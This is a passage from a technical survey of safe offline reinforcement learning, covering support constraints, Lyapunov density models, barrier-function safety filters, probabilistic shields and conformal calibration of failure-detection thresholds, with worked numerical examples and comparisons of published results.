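A policy can be nearly the best covered policy and still earn less than the behaviour policy. Suppose A is really worth 0.55, which is within its interval, and the estimates for B and C are right. The filter's policy then earns 0.55 and the behaviour policy earns 0.565. This is consistent with the theorem because the behaviour policy takes B a tenth of the time and so isn't a covered policy.

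Liu and colleagues' theorem improves on earlier analyses mainly by assuming less about coverage. Those analyses assumed concentrability, meaning no policy can visit any pair more than some fixed number of times as often as the log does. In the example, always taking A gives a ratio of 253/200, or about 1.3, and always taking B gives 253/3, or about 84. Under the old assumption, the error scales with the 84 even if nobody wants to take B, and a single untried action makes the ratio infinite. The newer theorem needs coverage only for the policy that the learned policy is compared with. If a nearly optimal policy stays within the data, the learned policy will be nearly optimal too.

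MOReL's theorem allows the best policy to leave the data, at a price. The price is at most

(2R_max / (1 − γ)) · E[γᵀ]

where R_max is the largest reward or penalty per step and T is the number of steps before the best policy first takes an unknown action. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, returns range from −100 to 100. The price can reach 181 if T is 10 but only about 1.3 if T is 500. A further term, 2γR_max α/(1 − γ)² for each of the two policies in the comparison, covers errors in the model. With the same numbers it is 19,800α, so the model has to be very accurate even on pairs that count as known. As the log grows without limit and the planner finds the best policy in the model, MOReL also does at least as well as the behaviour policy.

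Kidambi and colleagues show that better algorithms can't remove most of this price. They construct problems in which the best policy spends a small share ε of its discounted time on pairs missing from the log. Any method that learns only from the log then loses at least

(R_max / 4(1 − γ)²) · ε / ln(1/(1 − γ))

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.2%, the loss is about 1.1. The rewards on the missing pairs could account for at most 0.4 of that, and the rest comes about because a wrong choice at one of them affects what happens afterwards.

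### Actions that nobody tried

B at least has three examples. In many systems, such as film recommenders with huge catalogues, the log has none for most actions. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, study this problem for contextual bandits, which are decision problems with a single step. The system sees a user, picks a film, and receives a reward if the user watches it. A common way to estimate the reward of a new policy π from the log is

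(1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_β(aᵢ | xᵢ)] rᵢ

where xᵢ describes the user. If the new policy would pick a film twice as often as the behaviour policy did, that film's logged rewards count double. An untried film never appears in the sum, so the formula in effect gives it a reward of zero.

Leaving untried actions out of the estimate can mislead the learner. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 0 and a good policy has an expected reward of −0.1. A bad policy puts 60% of its probability on untried actions, each with a reward of −1, and has an expected reward of −0.7. The estimate omits the −0.6 from the untried actions, so both policies appear to have an expected reward of −0.1, and the learner may choose the bad one. Data from more users won't help, because the behaviour policy never takes those actions.

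Sachdeva and colleagues compare several ways to handle actions that the behaviour policy never takes: banning them, filling in rewards for them, or limiting the total probability that the new policy gives them. The last option doesn't require a list of these actions, because their total probability is roughly one minus the average of the weights π/π_β over the logged data. If the average is 0.9, the new policy gives these actions a total probability of about 10%.

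In tests on image labelling and credit-card data, banning unsupported actions did poorly, probably because it excluded some of the best ones. Filling in missing rewards with a model's predictions worked well when the model was good, but got worse as the researchers removed inputs from it. Limiting the total probability of unsupported actions did well throughout and needed no such model. This is evidence against very strict support limits only in problems like recommendation. A wrong label loses one reward, but an untried action might break a robot, and a mistake in a longer task affects every later step.

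### Changing the policy at only a few points

A density filter can also reject an action with plenty of evidence behind it. Suppose doctors gave a drug 1,000 times, and the patients ended up in 1,000 slightly different states and nearly all recovered. Each state has only one example, so the filter values them all at zero and the drug looks worthless. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar problem to show that Liu and colleagues' algorithm can miss the best action.

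Their own method estimates an action's value from the total rewards that followed it in the log, so the later states don't need to be common. It recommends an action only if the action has at least N∧ examples and its estimated value is no lower than the behaviour policy's average in that state. States with such an action are called decision points. In all other states the method returns DEFER and leaves the choice to whoever was making it before. In the example, A has 200 trials and its estimated value is above the log's overall average of 0.565, so the method recommends A. With only 15 trials of A, it would defer.

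The program never needs the behaviour policy's probabilities. The bound on its possible loss is also smaller than SPIBB's:

(V_max / (1 − γ)) √(ln(C/δ) / N∧)

C is the number of pairs with at least N∧ examples, so rarely visited states don't add to it. For the 5 × 5 grid, even if all 100 pairs pass a threshold of 20, the bound is about 12, compared with 128 for SPIBB. A bound of 12 is still far above the largest possible loss, which is 1.

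Sharma and colleagues tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid with a careless expert who usually chose the worst action in a few states. The method matched others on average and did better in the worst runs. SPIBB's worst runs got worse when it had to estimate the expert's probabilities.

The researchers also used records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. The program deferred more than 95% of the time, and its policy was the only one with a higher estimated value than the doctors' own. This value was estimated from logged data, without treating anyone. The short list of changes is also useful because a doctor can review it. But the method needs someone to defer to, so it suits a hospital better than a robot working alone.

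### Getting more out of the same log

Later work on SPIBB mostly aims to make it less cautious or extend it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the hard cut-off with a graded one, so the new policy can differ more from the old policy where estimates are more certain. The change improved both average and worst results in the paper's tests.

Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool examples across states. If a robot is equally likely to slip on any of 50 icy squares, four examples from each give 200 examples for estimating the slip probability. In some environments, pooling achieved the same performance with about a hundredth of the data. But an error in the pooled estimate affects all 50 squares. In three environments, the worst runs performed worse than the behaviour policy, and by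 a larger margin than under ordinary SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues point out that these losses were within the limit the theorem allows, but in a taxi task that limit was about 2,895, which is too loose to be reassuring.

*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) extends the rule to games. It trains several players from one shared log and falls back to a player's existing strategy wherever counts are low. It describes the fallback as a guarantee that performance can't drop below the baseline, a stronger claim than SPIBB's theorem, which allows a loss of up to ζ.

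These methods mostly count examples in a finite table of states. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the idea to large problems, but its agent keeps collecting data instead of learning from a fixed log. Each update may multiply an action's probability only by a factor between 2 − k and k, where k is a constant between 1 and 2. In the example, with k = 1.5, one update would raise the probability of the doubtful action B from 0.1 to 0.15, raise A's to 0.75 and cut action C's to 0.1. The next round of data would then show whether B is worth choosing more often. On 57 Atari games the method matched or beat PPO, a standard algorithm. It is unsuitable where trying B even slightly more often is unacceptable.

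### More reward, more damage

All of these guarantees concern expected return. Suppose A scrapes a warehouse rack in 1% of uses, B and C never do, and scrapes don't affect the reward. The behaviour policy then scrapes a rack in 0.7% of decisions, SPIBB's policy in 0.9%, and the density filter's and MOReL's policies in 1%. The new policies can therefore satisfy their theorems while scraping racks up to 43% more often than the behaviour policy.

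Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the same criticism of SPIBB. They add a shield, a rule that removes dangerous actions before SPIBB chooses among the rest. Designers must specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The program then estimates the transition probabilities from the log and uses Hoeffding's inequality to put an interval around each one. Using the worst values within those intervals, it calculates the chance of reaching a goal without passing through an unsafe state. The shield removes an action if the chance of failure exceeds a limit θ.

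This shield also acts as a support limit. An action that could cause an accident but hasn't in 20 trials may still have an accident probability of up to 0.30, so a limit of θ = 0.2 rules it out. After 200 trials without an accident, this upper bound falls to 0.10 and the action is allowed. The actual intervals are wider than in this example because they must all hold at once. If no action in a state meets the limit, the program allows the actions closest to meeting it, and the guarantee no longer applies in that state.

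Galesloot and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times on four small games and control problems. The shield helped most when data was scarce. In a version of Pac-Man, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every log size. However, the researchers judged safety by whether the return was negative, which works because every unsafe state in these problems carries a negative reward. The tests therefore don't show how much the shield helps when the reward omits the harm, as with the scraped racks.

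The limit θ also applies to each decision separately and ignores risks the agent has already taken. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of causing a crash, and the agent can always continue safely if it doesn't crash. With accurate estimates, a limit of 20% allows this action every time, but an agent that takes it 20 times in a row has a 64% chance of crashing.

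## How can an agent be kept near its data over a whole trajectory?

A support limit that checks each action separately can allow a series of well-supported actions that ends in a state where no action has support. Avoiding this requires checking where an action leads as well as how often it appears in the log. Lyapunov density models do this using an estimate of the data's density, and in-distribution barrier functions use a learned boundary around the logged states.

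### A corridor with a bad end

Kang and colleagues show the danger with an invented game. A player starts at position 0 on a line of whole numbers. Each action is a whole number, which the game adds to the position and also gives as the reward, so moving one place right gives a reward of 1 and moving one place left gives −1. For a planner that looks two steps ahead, the log contains the following.

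| Position | Logged actions | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Stay | 1/6 |
| −1 | One step left | 1/6 |
| 0 | One step left, one step right | 1/6 each |
| 1 | One step right | 1/6 |
| 2 | 100 different actions, from 0 to 99 | 1/600 each |

The support threshold is 1/6, and the planner is given the rules of the game and the exact shares, so there is no estimation error. Two steps right earn 2 and two steps left earn −2. Both plans use only pairs with a share of 1/6, so the planner goes right. At position 1, the only logged action is another step right, and at position 2 every action has a share of at most 1/600, a hundredth of the threshold. A player who had gone left could have stayed at position −2 forever, with a share of 1/6 at every step.

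A check on states alone would also miss the problem, because the log contains position 2 as often as position −2. Players tried 100 different actions at position 2, so the log has little data on each.

A planner that looked three steps ahead would detect the trap, but it would fail again if the corridor were one position longer at each end. Looking further ahead also takes more computation and lets errors in a learned model build up. Planners of this kind often look only 10 or 20 steps ahead, in tasks that last far longer.

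### Control-invariant sets

A control-invariant set is a set of states within which some choice of actions can keep the system forever. In symbols, a set C is control-invariant if

for every s₀ in C there are actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … such that s_t is in C for all t ≥ 0

A car driving towards a cliff can be in such a set as long as it can brake in time. Once it is going too fast to stop, it has left the set, although it is still on the road. The definition requires only that suitable actions exist, so an agent inside the set can leave it by choosing the wrong action.

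Kang and colleagues apply the same idea to state-action pairs. A set of pairs is invariant if an agent that starts from any pair in the set can choose actions that keep every later pair in it. In the corridor, five pairs meet the threshold of 1/6, but the largest invariant set contains only three of them: left from 0, left from −1, and stay at −2. It excludes the two steps to the right, even though they have just as much data.

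The share of the supported set that is invariant depends on how the data was collected. The paper illustrates this with a simulated system that spirals outwards unless corrected. When the data came from random actions centred on zero, the actions in the densest region were close to zero, so the system soon drifted out of it. Only a very small part near the centre was invariant. When the data came from a noisy stabilising controller, most of the densest region was invariant, because the logged actions included the corrections.

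### How a Lyapunov density model works

Control engineers often prove stability with a control Lyapunov function, which assigns an energy to every state. The energy is zero at a chosen resting point and positive everywhere else. From any state, some action leads to a state with the same energy or less, so a controller can always keep the energy from rising.

A Lyapunov density model replaces the resting point with the training data. It is a continuous function G(s, a) that meets two conditions, where f(s, a) is the state that follows:

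1. For every pair (s, a), there is a next action a′ with G(f(s, a), a′) ≤ G(s, a).
2. For every pair (s, a), G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a).

Condition 2 gives unfamiliar pairs a high energy because −log P is large where data is scarce. Together, the two conditions guarantee that the agent can stay within its data. If the agent starts at a pair with G ≤ −log c, for some density c, condition 1 provides a next action whose G is no higher. The same is true at each later step, so the agent can keep G ≤ −log c throughout. By condition 2, every pair it visits then has −log P ≤ −log c, so its density is at least c.

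Many functions meet both conditions. The one that restricts the agent least is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(s_t, a_t)

The formula finds the lowest data share in each possible future, then selects the future where that lowest share is highest. In the corridor, every future that begins with a step right includes a pair with a share of 1/600 or less, so G is log 600, or about 6.40. After a step left, there is a future in which the share never drops below 1/6, so G is log 6, or about 1.79. A threshold of 1/6 allows values of G up to 1.79, so it rules out starting with a step right.

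This formula gives the largest possible invariant sets. If a larger one existed, then from each of its extra pairs some trajectory would keep the density at c or above. The formula would give those pairs a value of at most −log c, so they would already be in the set.

A program doesn't have to search through all futures. It can start with G equal to E, where E(s, a) = −log P(s, a), and repeat the update

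G(s, a) ← max{E(s, a), min over a′ of G(f(s, a), a′)}

The corridor needs two rounds.

| State-action pair | Start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 2 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| Right from 1 | 1.79 | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| Right from 0 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 6.40 |
| Left from 0 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

The high value moves back one step per update, much as rewards do in ordinary value learning. MOReL's HALT penalty also moves back this way, but a large enough reward can outweigh a distant penalty. G does not include reward, so engineers can reuse it for any task with the same system and data.

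### Learning the function and planning with it

In practice, the density and the function f are unknown. Kang and colleagues train a normalising flow for the density and a neural network for G, using the next states in the log in place of f. They train a second network to output the action with the lowest G, because an exact search over continuous actions would take too long.

Taking the minimum over next actions causes the reverse of the overestimation problem in value learning, because an action missing from the log can look well supported if its estimated G is too low. The researchers therefore add a penalty, adapted from the conservative Q-learning algorithm, that discourages low estimates of G for actions outside the log.

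The finished function then limits a planner that uses a learned model of the environment. At each step the planner looks for the actions that

maximise r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H)  subject to  G(s_t, a_t) ≤ −log c for every t from 1 to H

The agent carries out only the first of these actions and then plans again. If none of its candidate plans meets the limit, it takes the action that the second network proposes.

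The method can predict that the agent will leave the data only when the logged transitions contain evidence of it. In the warehouse example, every logged run at full speed along a dry aisle continued onto more dry floor, so G would allow full speed right up to the edge of the new puddle. The theory also assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state, so it can't account for a random skid. If sensors show only part of the state, the theory models the average next observation and adds an error term for the variation around it.

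### The guarantee under learning errors

The proof above assumes a perfect G. For a learned one, Kang and colleagues bound the average error over the data after K updates:

average error ≤ R · ε / (1 − γ) + γᴷ · M

Here ε is the largest average error that any single round of training leaves, M is the largest initial error, and γ is a discount factor that multiplies future values of G in the update. R is the recoverability constant, the largest factor by which density can rise between a logged pair and any pair the agent can reach from it:

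R = sup P(s_T, a_T) / P(s₀, a₀)

In the corridor, R is 100, because a player at position 2 can jump back to a pair with a share of 1/6. However, the proof step that introduces R doesn't match this definition. It needs the inverse ratio, P(s₀, a₀) / P(s_T, a_T), which measures how far density can fall. Taken over all actions, that ratio is infinite whenever some action leads to a pair with no data, which makes the bound vacuous.

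With R as the paper uses it, a first action whose learned G is at most −log c guarantees that for every later step t there are actions with

log P(s_t, a_t) ≥ γ⁻ᵗ · [log c − R · ε · exp(ε_p) / (c(1 − γ))] − ε_p

where ε_p is the largest error in the estimated log density and the number of updates is very large. The factor γ⁻ᵗ grows with time and weakens the promise, because discounting makes scarce data in the distant future look less scarce than it is. Suppose that learning is perfect, c is 1/6 and γ is 0.99. The guaranteed share is 0.167 at the start, about 0.0075 after 100 steps, and less than two in a million after 200.

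Learning errors also weaken the guarantee considerably. With R = 100 and the same c and γ, a training error of 0.0001 subtracts 6 from the log density, which divides the guaranteed share by about 400 even at the first step. The bound also guarantees only that suitable actions exist, so the planner still has to find them.

If a system settles within a known number of steps, γ can be 1. The guarantee then doesn't weaken over time, although the error term grows with the number of steps the system takes to settle. A plain density limit gives a comparable guarantee only within the planning horizon, and the corridor example shows this weakness.

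### Hopping, landing and insulin

Kang and colleagues tested the method in simulations of a one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and a patient with diabetes. The hopper had to reach a target position, the lander had to reach a particular landing pad, and the diabetes controller had to choose insulin doses that kept blood glucose near 140. The logs contained about 8.5 million, 1.65 million and 1 million steps, respectively. They compared the same planner with a Lyapunov density model, a plain density limit, a limit on disagreement among five dynamics models, and no limit.

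The Lyapunov density model achieved the highest reward in all three tasks, both when each method used its best threshold and when rewards were totalled over a range of thresholds. The planner rarely succeeded without a limit.

With a very loose threshold, the hopper exploited errors in its model and fell over. With a medium one, it hopped to the target. With the strictest, it stayed within its data by standing still, so it made no progress toward the target.

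Two details make this comparison harder to interpret. The planner looked only one step ahead in every task, which is the setting where a plain density limit is weakest, so G's advantage might shrink with longer plans. Before training G, the researchers also assigned very low density to the points where hopper and lander runs had ended in failure, which gave G some information about harm that the plain density model apparently didn't have. They didn't do this in the glucose task, so that task is the cleaner test.

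### Correcting an agent that is already trained

A Lyapunov density model normally has to be trained separately. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) applies a similar condition to an already trained agent without changing its parameters. The agent is a transformer, a neural network that predicts the next items in a sequence, and it has learned from the log to predict both actions and states.

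Before a real run, the program generates several imagined runs from the starting state and finds the point of lowest estimated density in each. It keeps the run whose minimum density is highest, and gives the transformer the few steps leading up to that minimum as a prompt. It then generates more imagined runs from this prompt and picks the one in which the Lyapunov condition holds at the most steps. It uses a short extract from that run as the prompt for the real run.

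On 12 simulated navigation tasks, the researchers applied this procedure to a transformer trained with cost labels. The average normalised cost fell from 1.18 to 0.895, where 1 is the limit, and the average reward hardly changed. The number of tasks over the limit fell from nine to three. The cost rose slightly in three tasks, one of which was already over the limit.

The procedure also lowered the average cost incurred by a transformer trained without cost labels. Han and colleagues attribute this to the logs, in which expert drivers mostly kept to safe areas, so regions with dense data also had low cost. Results on walking and hopping robots fit that explanation. With expert data, the procedure reduced a simulated humanoid's failure rate from 20% to 10%. With medium-quality data, a hopper failed in every run, with or without the procedure.

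A theorem in the paper bounds the chance that the selected run leaves the invariant set, and the bound shrinks as the program simulates more runs. But these runs come from the learned model, so simulating more of them cannot correct the model's errors about the real environment.

### In-distribution barrier functions

A barrier function marks out a region and limits how fast the system may approach the edge. It is a function B(x) of the state that is at least zero inside the region and negative outside. The system stays inside if every action u satisfies

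dB/dt + κ(B) ≥ 0

where κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. Suppose that B is a robot's distance from a wall in metres and κ(B) is half of B. At 2 metres, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second, at 0.2 metres at up to 0.1, and at the wall not at all.

The safety filter picks the allowed action closest to the one the controller asked for:

minimise ‖u − u_ref‖²  subject to  dB/dt + κ(B) ≥ 0

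If the controller commands 1.5 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres, the filter reduces this to 1, but it would leave a command of 0.8 unchanged. When the action enters the equations of motion linearly, the filter's calculation is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve about a thousand times per second.

Designing B by hand requires knowing both the hazard and the equations of motion. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, learn it from camera images and safe demonstrations alone, with the logged states as the region to stay in. An encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, and a learned model predicts how these change with each action. The barrier function is a network that minimises

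w₁ · average of [ε₁ − B(x)]⁺ over logged states
+ w₂ · average of [ε₂ + B(x)]⁺ over contrastive states
+ w₃ · average of [ε₃ − (dB/dt + κ(B))]⁺ over logged states and actions

where [z]⁺ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The ε's are small margins and the w's are weights. The first line pushes B above zero on the data, and the second pushes it below zero on states that stand in for unfamiliar ones. The third enforces the barrier condition for every logged action, so that the filter will allow as many of them as possible.

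The demonstrations contain no unfamiliar states, so the program has to generate the contrastive states itself. It first trains a model to imitate the demonstrator. It then draws random actions at each logged state, keeps those whose density under the imitation model is below a threshold, and predicts the next state each would lead to. These predicted states lie just outside the data, where the network needs to place the boundary.

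The first test used a robot in a 10-metre square room with a large obstacle in the middle, and a controller that headed straight for the goal. The second used a car in a corridor with four right-angled turns, and a controller that only drove forwards. The collision rate is the share of time that the robot or car spent in a collision or, for the robot, outside the room. Intervention is the total squared change that the filter made to the controller's actions.

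| Filter | Navigation: collisions | Navigation: intervention | Driving: collisions | Driving: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.28% | 109 | 1.56% | 278 |
| Density of actions, strictest threshold | 2.48% | 189 | 8.78% | 751 |
| Ensemble disagreement, best threshold | 42.9% | 53 | 78.6% | 43 |

The barrier function had the fewest collisions and interfered much less than the strict density filter. With looser thresholds, the density filter did far worse, with collision rates of up to 35.6% in navigation, even though it had the advantage of using the true state instead of images. But both baselines tested 200 random actions and let the controller's own action through if none passed. This meant they stopped filtering where data support ran out, and a different fallback might have narrowed the gap.

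These results also depend on what the demonstrations contain. Castañeda and colleagues require that failure still be avoidable from every logged state. Xue and colleagues describe robot logs that operators cut off just before impact. Those logs would violate this requirement, and the network would learn to treat the last moment before a crash as safe.

The paper states that the method doesn't guarantee invariance. Training encourages the barrier conditions at a finite number of points, and nothing ensures that they hold between those points.

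### Retests and newer barrier functions

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, retested in-distribution barrier functions and compared them with a new design. The new method uses logs with labelled safe and unsafe states. It also samples random actions and lowers B at the states they would lead to, without declaring those states unsafe. In the table, the navigation rows are for a controller that imitates the log. The costs are averages over five controllers, normalised so that the limit is 1.

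| Test | No filter | In-distribution barrier | Conservative barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: runs with a collision | 21.8% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Navigation: runs that reached the goal | 96.2% | 9.6% | 95.4% |
| Navigation from images: runs with a collision | 36% | 14% | 0% |
| Navigation from images: runs that reached the goal | 98% | 96% | 86% |
| Swimming robot: cost | 1.49 | 5.10 | 0.59 |
| Hopping robot: cost | 0.74 | 2.23 | 0.31 |

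When the same controllers are compared with and without the older filter, the filter reduced collisions in both navigation tasks. In the first task, it also kept the robot from reaching its goal in about nine runs out of ten. The paper's averages misleadingly show collisions rising from 14.1% to 34.5% with the filter, because the filtered average includes a third controller that always collided and has no unfiltered result.

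The swimming and hopping results are stronger evidence because they compare the same five controllers with and without the filter. In these tasks, the older filter more than tripled the number of speed-limit breaches. Contradictory labels are a likely cause. Where logged runs lie close together, a contrastive state made from one run can coincide with a real state from another, so the network is trained to classify the same state as both inside and outside the data. Tabbara and Sibai give this explanation for the first navigation task, and note that camera images of neighbouring runs overlap less.

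The older filter was also sensitive to the density threshold that selects contrastive actions. If the threshold was high, the network often gave every state the same value until someone retuned its other settings. The conservative barrier was easier to train, but it also lacks a formal guarantee.

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, argue that both kinds of barrier permit too little, because they follow the distribution of the data without asking whether a state actually leads to harm. Their method starts from a known safety margin ℓ(x), such as the distance to an obstacle, and uses the update

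B(x_t) = min{ℓ(x_t), max over u of B(x_{t+1})}

This is the Lyapunov density update with the maximum and minimum swapped and physical margin in place of data density. The filter by Seo and colleagues looks ahead in a similar way but also counts high model uncertainty as a failure. To avoid evaluating unlogged actions, Tayal and colleagues replace the maximum with an average that gives extra weight to the best outcomes among logged actions. They prove that the system stays inside the region for one step, assuming no learning error.

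Labels are often scarce, so *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (2025) trains on both labelled and unlabelled runs.

### How close learned sets come to being invariant

Researchers can test invariance by sampling states from a learned set and checking whether the system can stay in the set. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) did this for two learned safe sets used in robot control. Neither was exactly invariant, and almost 1% of the sampled states violated the condition. A looser condition allows the robot to leave the set if it can return 2 to 45 steps later. This condition still failed in 0.62% of states for one set and 0.52% for the other.

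A failure rate below 1% may be acceptable for a single state, but the risk adds up over a long run, as it does under a shield that limits each decision separately. Real runs don't sample states at random, so the failure rate per step could be much lower, or higher if the controller tends to push the system towards the edge of the set.

Data is also thinnest at the edge. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) notes that a Lyapunov function trained only on visited states may fail on states that a later policy reaches. The paper's solution is to train also on states drawn evenly from everything physically possible, and on states chosen because they come closest to violating the condition. This requires a way to predict what happens in those states, which a fixed log doesn't provide. Covering the states well also takes many samples. For a simple robot arm described by ten numbers,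 the error bound shrinks with the twelfth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many.

### Starting from a policy that is already safe

Learning an invariant set is unnecessary if the behaviour policy already stays in one. If that policy can never reach an unsafe state, no policy that uses only its actions can either, because every path open to the new policy was also open to the old one. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) builds on this idea. Its behaviour policy can be a hand-written controller with added randomness, or a model that imitates a log of safe runs. The behaviour policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the learner to find a better policy.

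The method trains a value function with the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γλ · ln Σ π_b(a′ | s′) · exp(Q(s′, a′) / λ)

where the sum runs over the next actions a′ and π_b is the behaviour policy. Actions that the behaviour policy rarely takes contribute little to the sum, unless their estimated value is very high. The final policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to π_b(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ).

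The setting λ determines how closely the new policy follows the behaviour policy. Suppose the behaviour policy takes one action 99% of the time and another 1%, with estimated values of 1 and 2. The new policy takes the rare action 2.7% of the time with λ = 1, and 99.6% of the time with λ = 0.1. The formula also requires every action to have a nonzero probability under π_b, so Lim and colleagues mix in a little uniform randomness. The new policy therefore strongly prefers supported actions but isn't strictly limited to them, so the argument about shared paths no longer fully applies.

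The safe set is only assumed to be safe, because the behaviour policy could cause an accident even if its log contains none. A model that imitates the log may also assign some probability to actions that leave the set. The paper acknowledges that a small chance of reaching unsafe states remains in practice.

In FrozenLake, a small grid with holes to avoid, the method learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning from the same behaviour policy. It also gave lower values to squares near the holes, even though the agent never fell into one during training. In CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, the method learned well in four of six settings, and the pole generally tilted less than under other methods with similar returns. In the other two settings, which combined continuous actions with a behaviour policy estimated from data, the method was too cautious and earned low returns,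 while some other algorithms did better by extrapolating beyond the data.

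## How large should the permitted region be, and can it grow?

Every support limit needs a threshold. If it is too loose, the agent can exploit errors in its model, and if it is too strict, the agent stops doing useful work. Kang and colleagues' hopping robot fell over when the threshold was too loose and stood still when it was too strict. Designers can set the threshold by hand, use a percentile of the data, or calibrate it on held-out runs. The region can grow safely only with new data, which some methods let the agent collect at the region's edge.

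### Hand-set cut-offs and percentiles

Choosing a cut-off by hand works well when the measure has a clear meaning. With a count threshold of 20, for example, the estimate of an average reward between 0 and 1 is off by at most 0.30 with 95% probability, and an engineer can decide whether that is good enough.

Many other measures have no natural scale, so designers adjust the cut-off until the system behaves acceptably. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) describe a filter that overrides a robot's action when the estimated safety value of the next state is too low. They set the cut-off at 0.15 in simulation to balance safety against performance, and at 0.2 on a real robot arm. Neither number corresponds to a particular chance of an accident. Finding such numbers also takes trial runs, which can cause accidents.

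A threshold set as a percentile works whatever the scale of the measurements. Liu and colleagues excluded the rarest 2% of states, and Wang and colleagues used a percentile of the reconstruction errors on their training data. However, a fixed percentile always excludes the same share of the data. If the dataset grows a hundredfold, the rarest 2% of states are still excluded, even though they now have far more examples.

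Cut-offs set at a percentile of the training data also tend to cause more false alarms than designers expect. A model usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so new runs look less familiar even when nothing has changed. Calculating the percentile over steps instead of whole runs makes this worse. If a cut-off flags 1% of ordinary steps and the steps are independent, about 63% of ordinary 100-step runs will contain at least one false alarm. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so the real share would be lower, but it could still be far above 1%.

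### The conformal rule

Conformal calibration solves both problems by using held-out data and treating each run as one example. Suppose the warehouse robot completes 99 ordinary runs that were not used in training. Each run is scored by the highest unfamiliarity at any of its steps. The designer wants at most a 5% chance of an alarm during the next run if it is also ordinary.

The rule assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. This holds if the runs are independent and come from the same source. The new run's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of the n held-out scores, the new score stays at or below it exactly when its rank is at most k (ignoring ties). Therefore

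P(new score ≤ threshold) = k / (n + 1)

To keep the false alarm rate at or below α, the designer picks the smallest k for which this probability is at least 1 − α:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new ordinary run triggers an alarm only if its score ranks 96th to 100th, which has a probability of 5 in 100. This argument assumes only that the scores are exchangeable, so it holds even if the model that produces them is poor.

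The rule needs at least 19 runs for a 5% error rate. With 12 runs, k would be 13, but there is no 13th score. Even if the designer used the largest of the 12 scores as the threshold, the false alarm rate could be as high as 1/13, or 7.7%.

The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over the sets of held-out runs the designer might have collected. For sets of 99 runs, the actual rate has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so a designer with an unlucky set could get false alarms on 8% or 9% of ordinary runs.

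### Missed dangers and changed behaviour

The rule limits how often the filter flags familiar runs by mistake, but not how often it misses dangerous ones. Suppose 950 of the robot's next 1,000 runs are ordinary and 50 end in a collision. The designer can expect at most about 48 false alarms, but the filter could miss any number of the collisions. If the collision runs look as familiar as the ordinary ones, it will miss about 95% of them. This could easily happen at the loading-bay corner, where the log already contains 400 crashes.

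To bound the chance of missing a danger, the designer needs examples of dangerous runs. With 99 runs that ended in collisions, the designer could set the threshold at the fifth smallest of their scores. A new collision run of the same kind would then have a 5% chance of scoring at or below the threshold and being missed. But the designer has to collect the 99 collision runs first, and the bound doesn't cover new kinds of accident. The robot will also stop often if many ordinary runs score above the threshold.

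Exchangeability can fail once the filter intervenes. An alarm that only ends the run causes no problem, because the filter changes nothing before that point. But if the filter replaces an action and lets the robot continue, the robot enters states that the calibration runs may not contain. For example, it might brake before a puddle and reverse, which it never did in the 99 calibration runs. The filter then treats reversing as unfamiliar and intervenes again. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that filtering can break exchangeability if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions. In their simulations, Seo and colleagues' filter, which also has a calibrated threshold, often intervened so persistently that the robot arm stalled.

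Recalibrating with the filter on doesn't fully solve this, because a new threshold changes when the filter intervenes and therefore which states the robot visits. A designer can instead fix the threshold and measure the false alarm rate on fresh filtered runs. This shows how often the filter interferes, but it no longer guarantees a rate chosen in advance.

### Thresholds that vary over a run

A constant threshold also does not change with the stages of a task. Gripping an object may look less familiar than moving an empty arm, even in a perfect run. A threshold high enough to allow gripping could be too loose for the rest of the task.

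FAIL-Detect, a method by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, uses a threshold that changes over time. It monitors robots that imitate human demonstrations and needs only successful runs for training and calibration. The researchers tested several scores, including a new one called logpZO. A neural network f learns to turn an observation O, which combines image features and the robot's own state, into random noise Z. At run time, the program computes

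Z = O + f(O, 0)  and  score = ‖Z‖²

For a familiar observation, Z should resemble a draw from a standard Gaussian. An unfamiliar observation should give a Z farther from zero and therefore a higher score. Unlike an ordinary flow density, this score needs no correction for how the network stretches space, which is hard to estimate when the input has many dimensions.

To set the threshold, the program splits the successful calibration runs into two groups. From one group it computes the average score μ(t) at each time t and a measure of spread s(t). For each run j in the other group, it finds the largest scaled rise above the average:

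D_j = max over t of (score_j(t) − μ(t)) / s(t)

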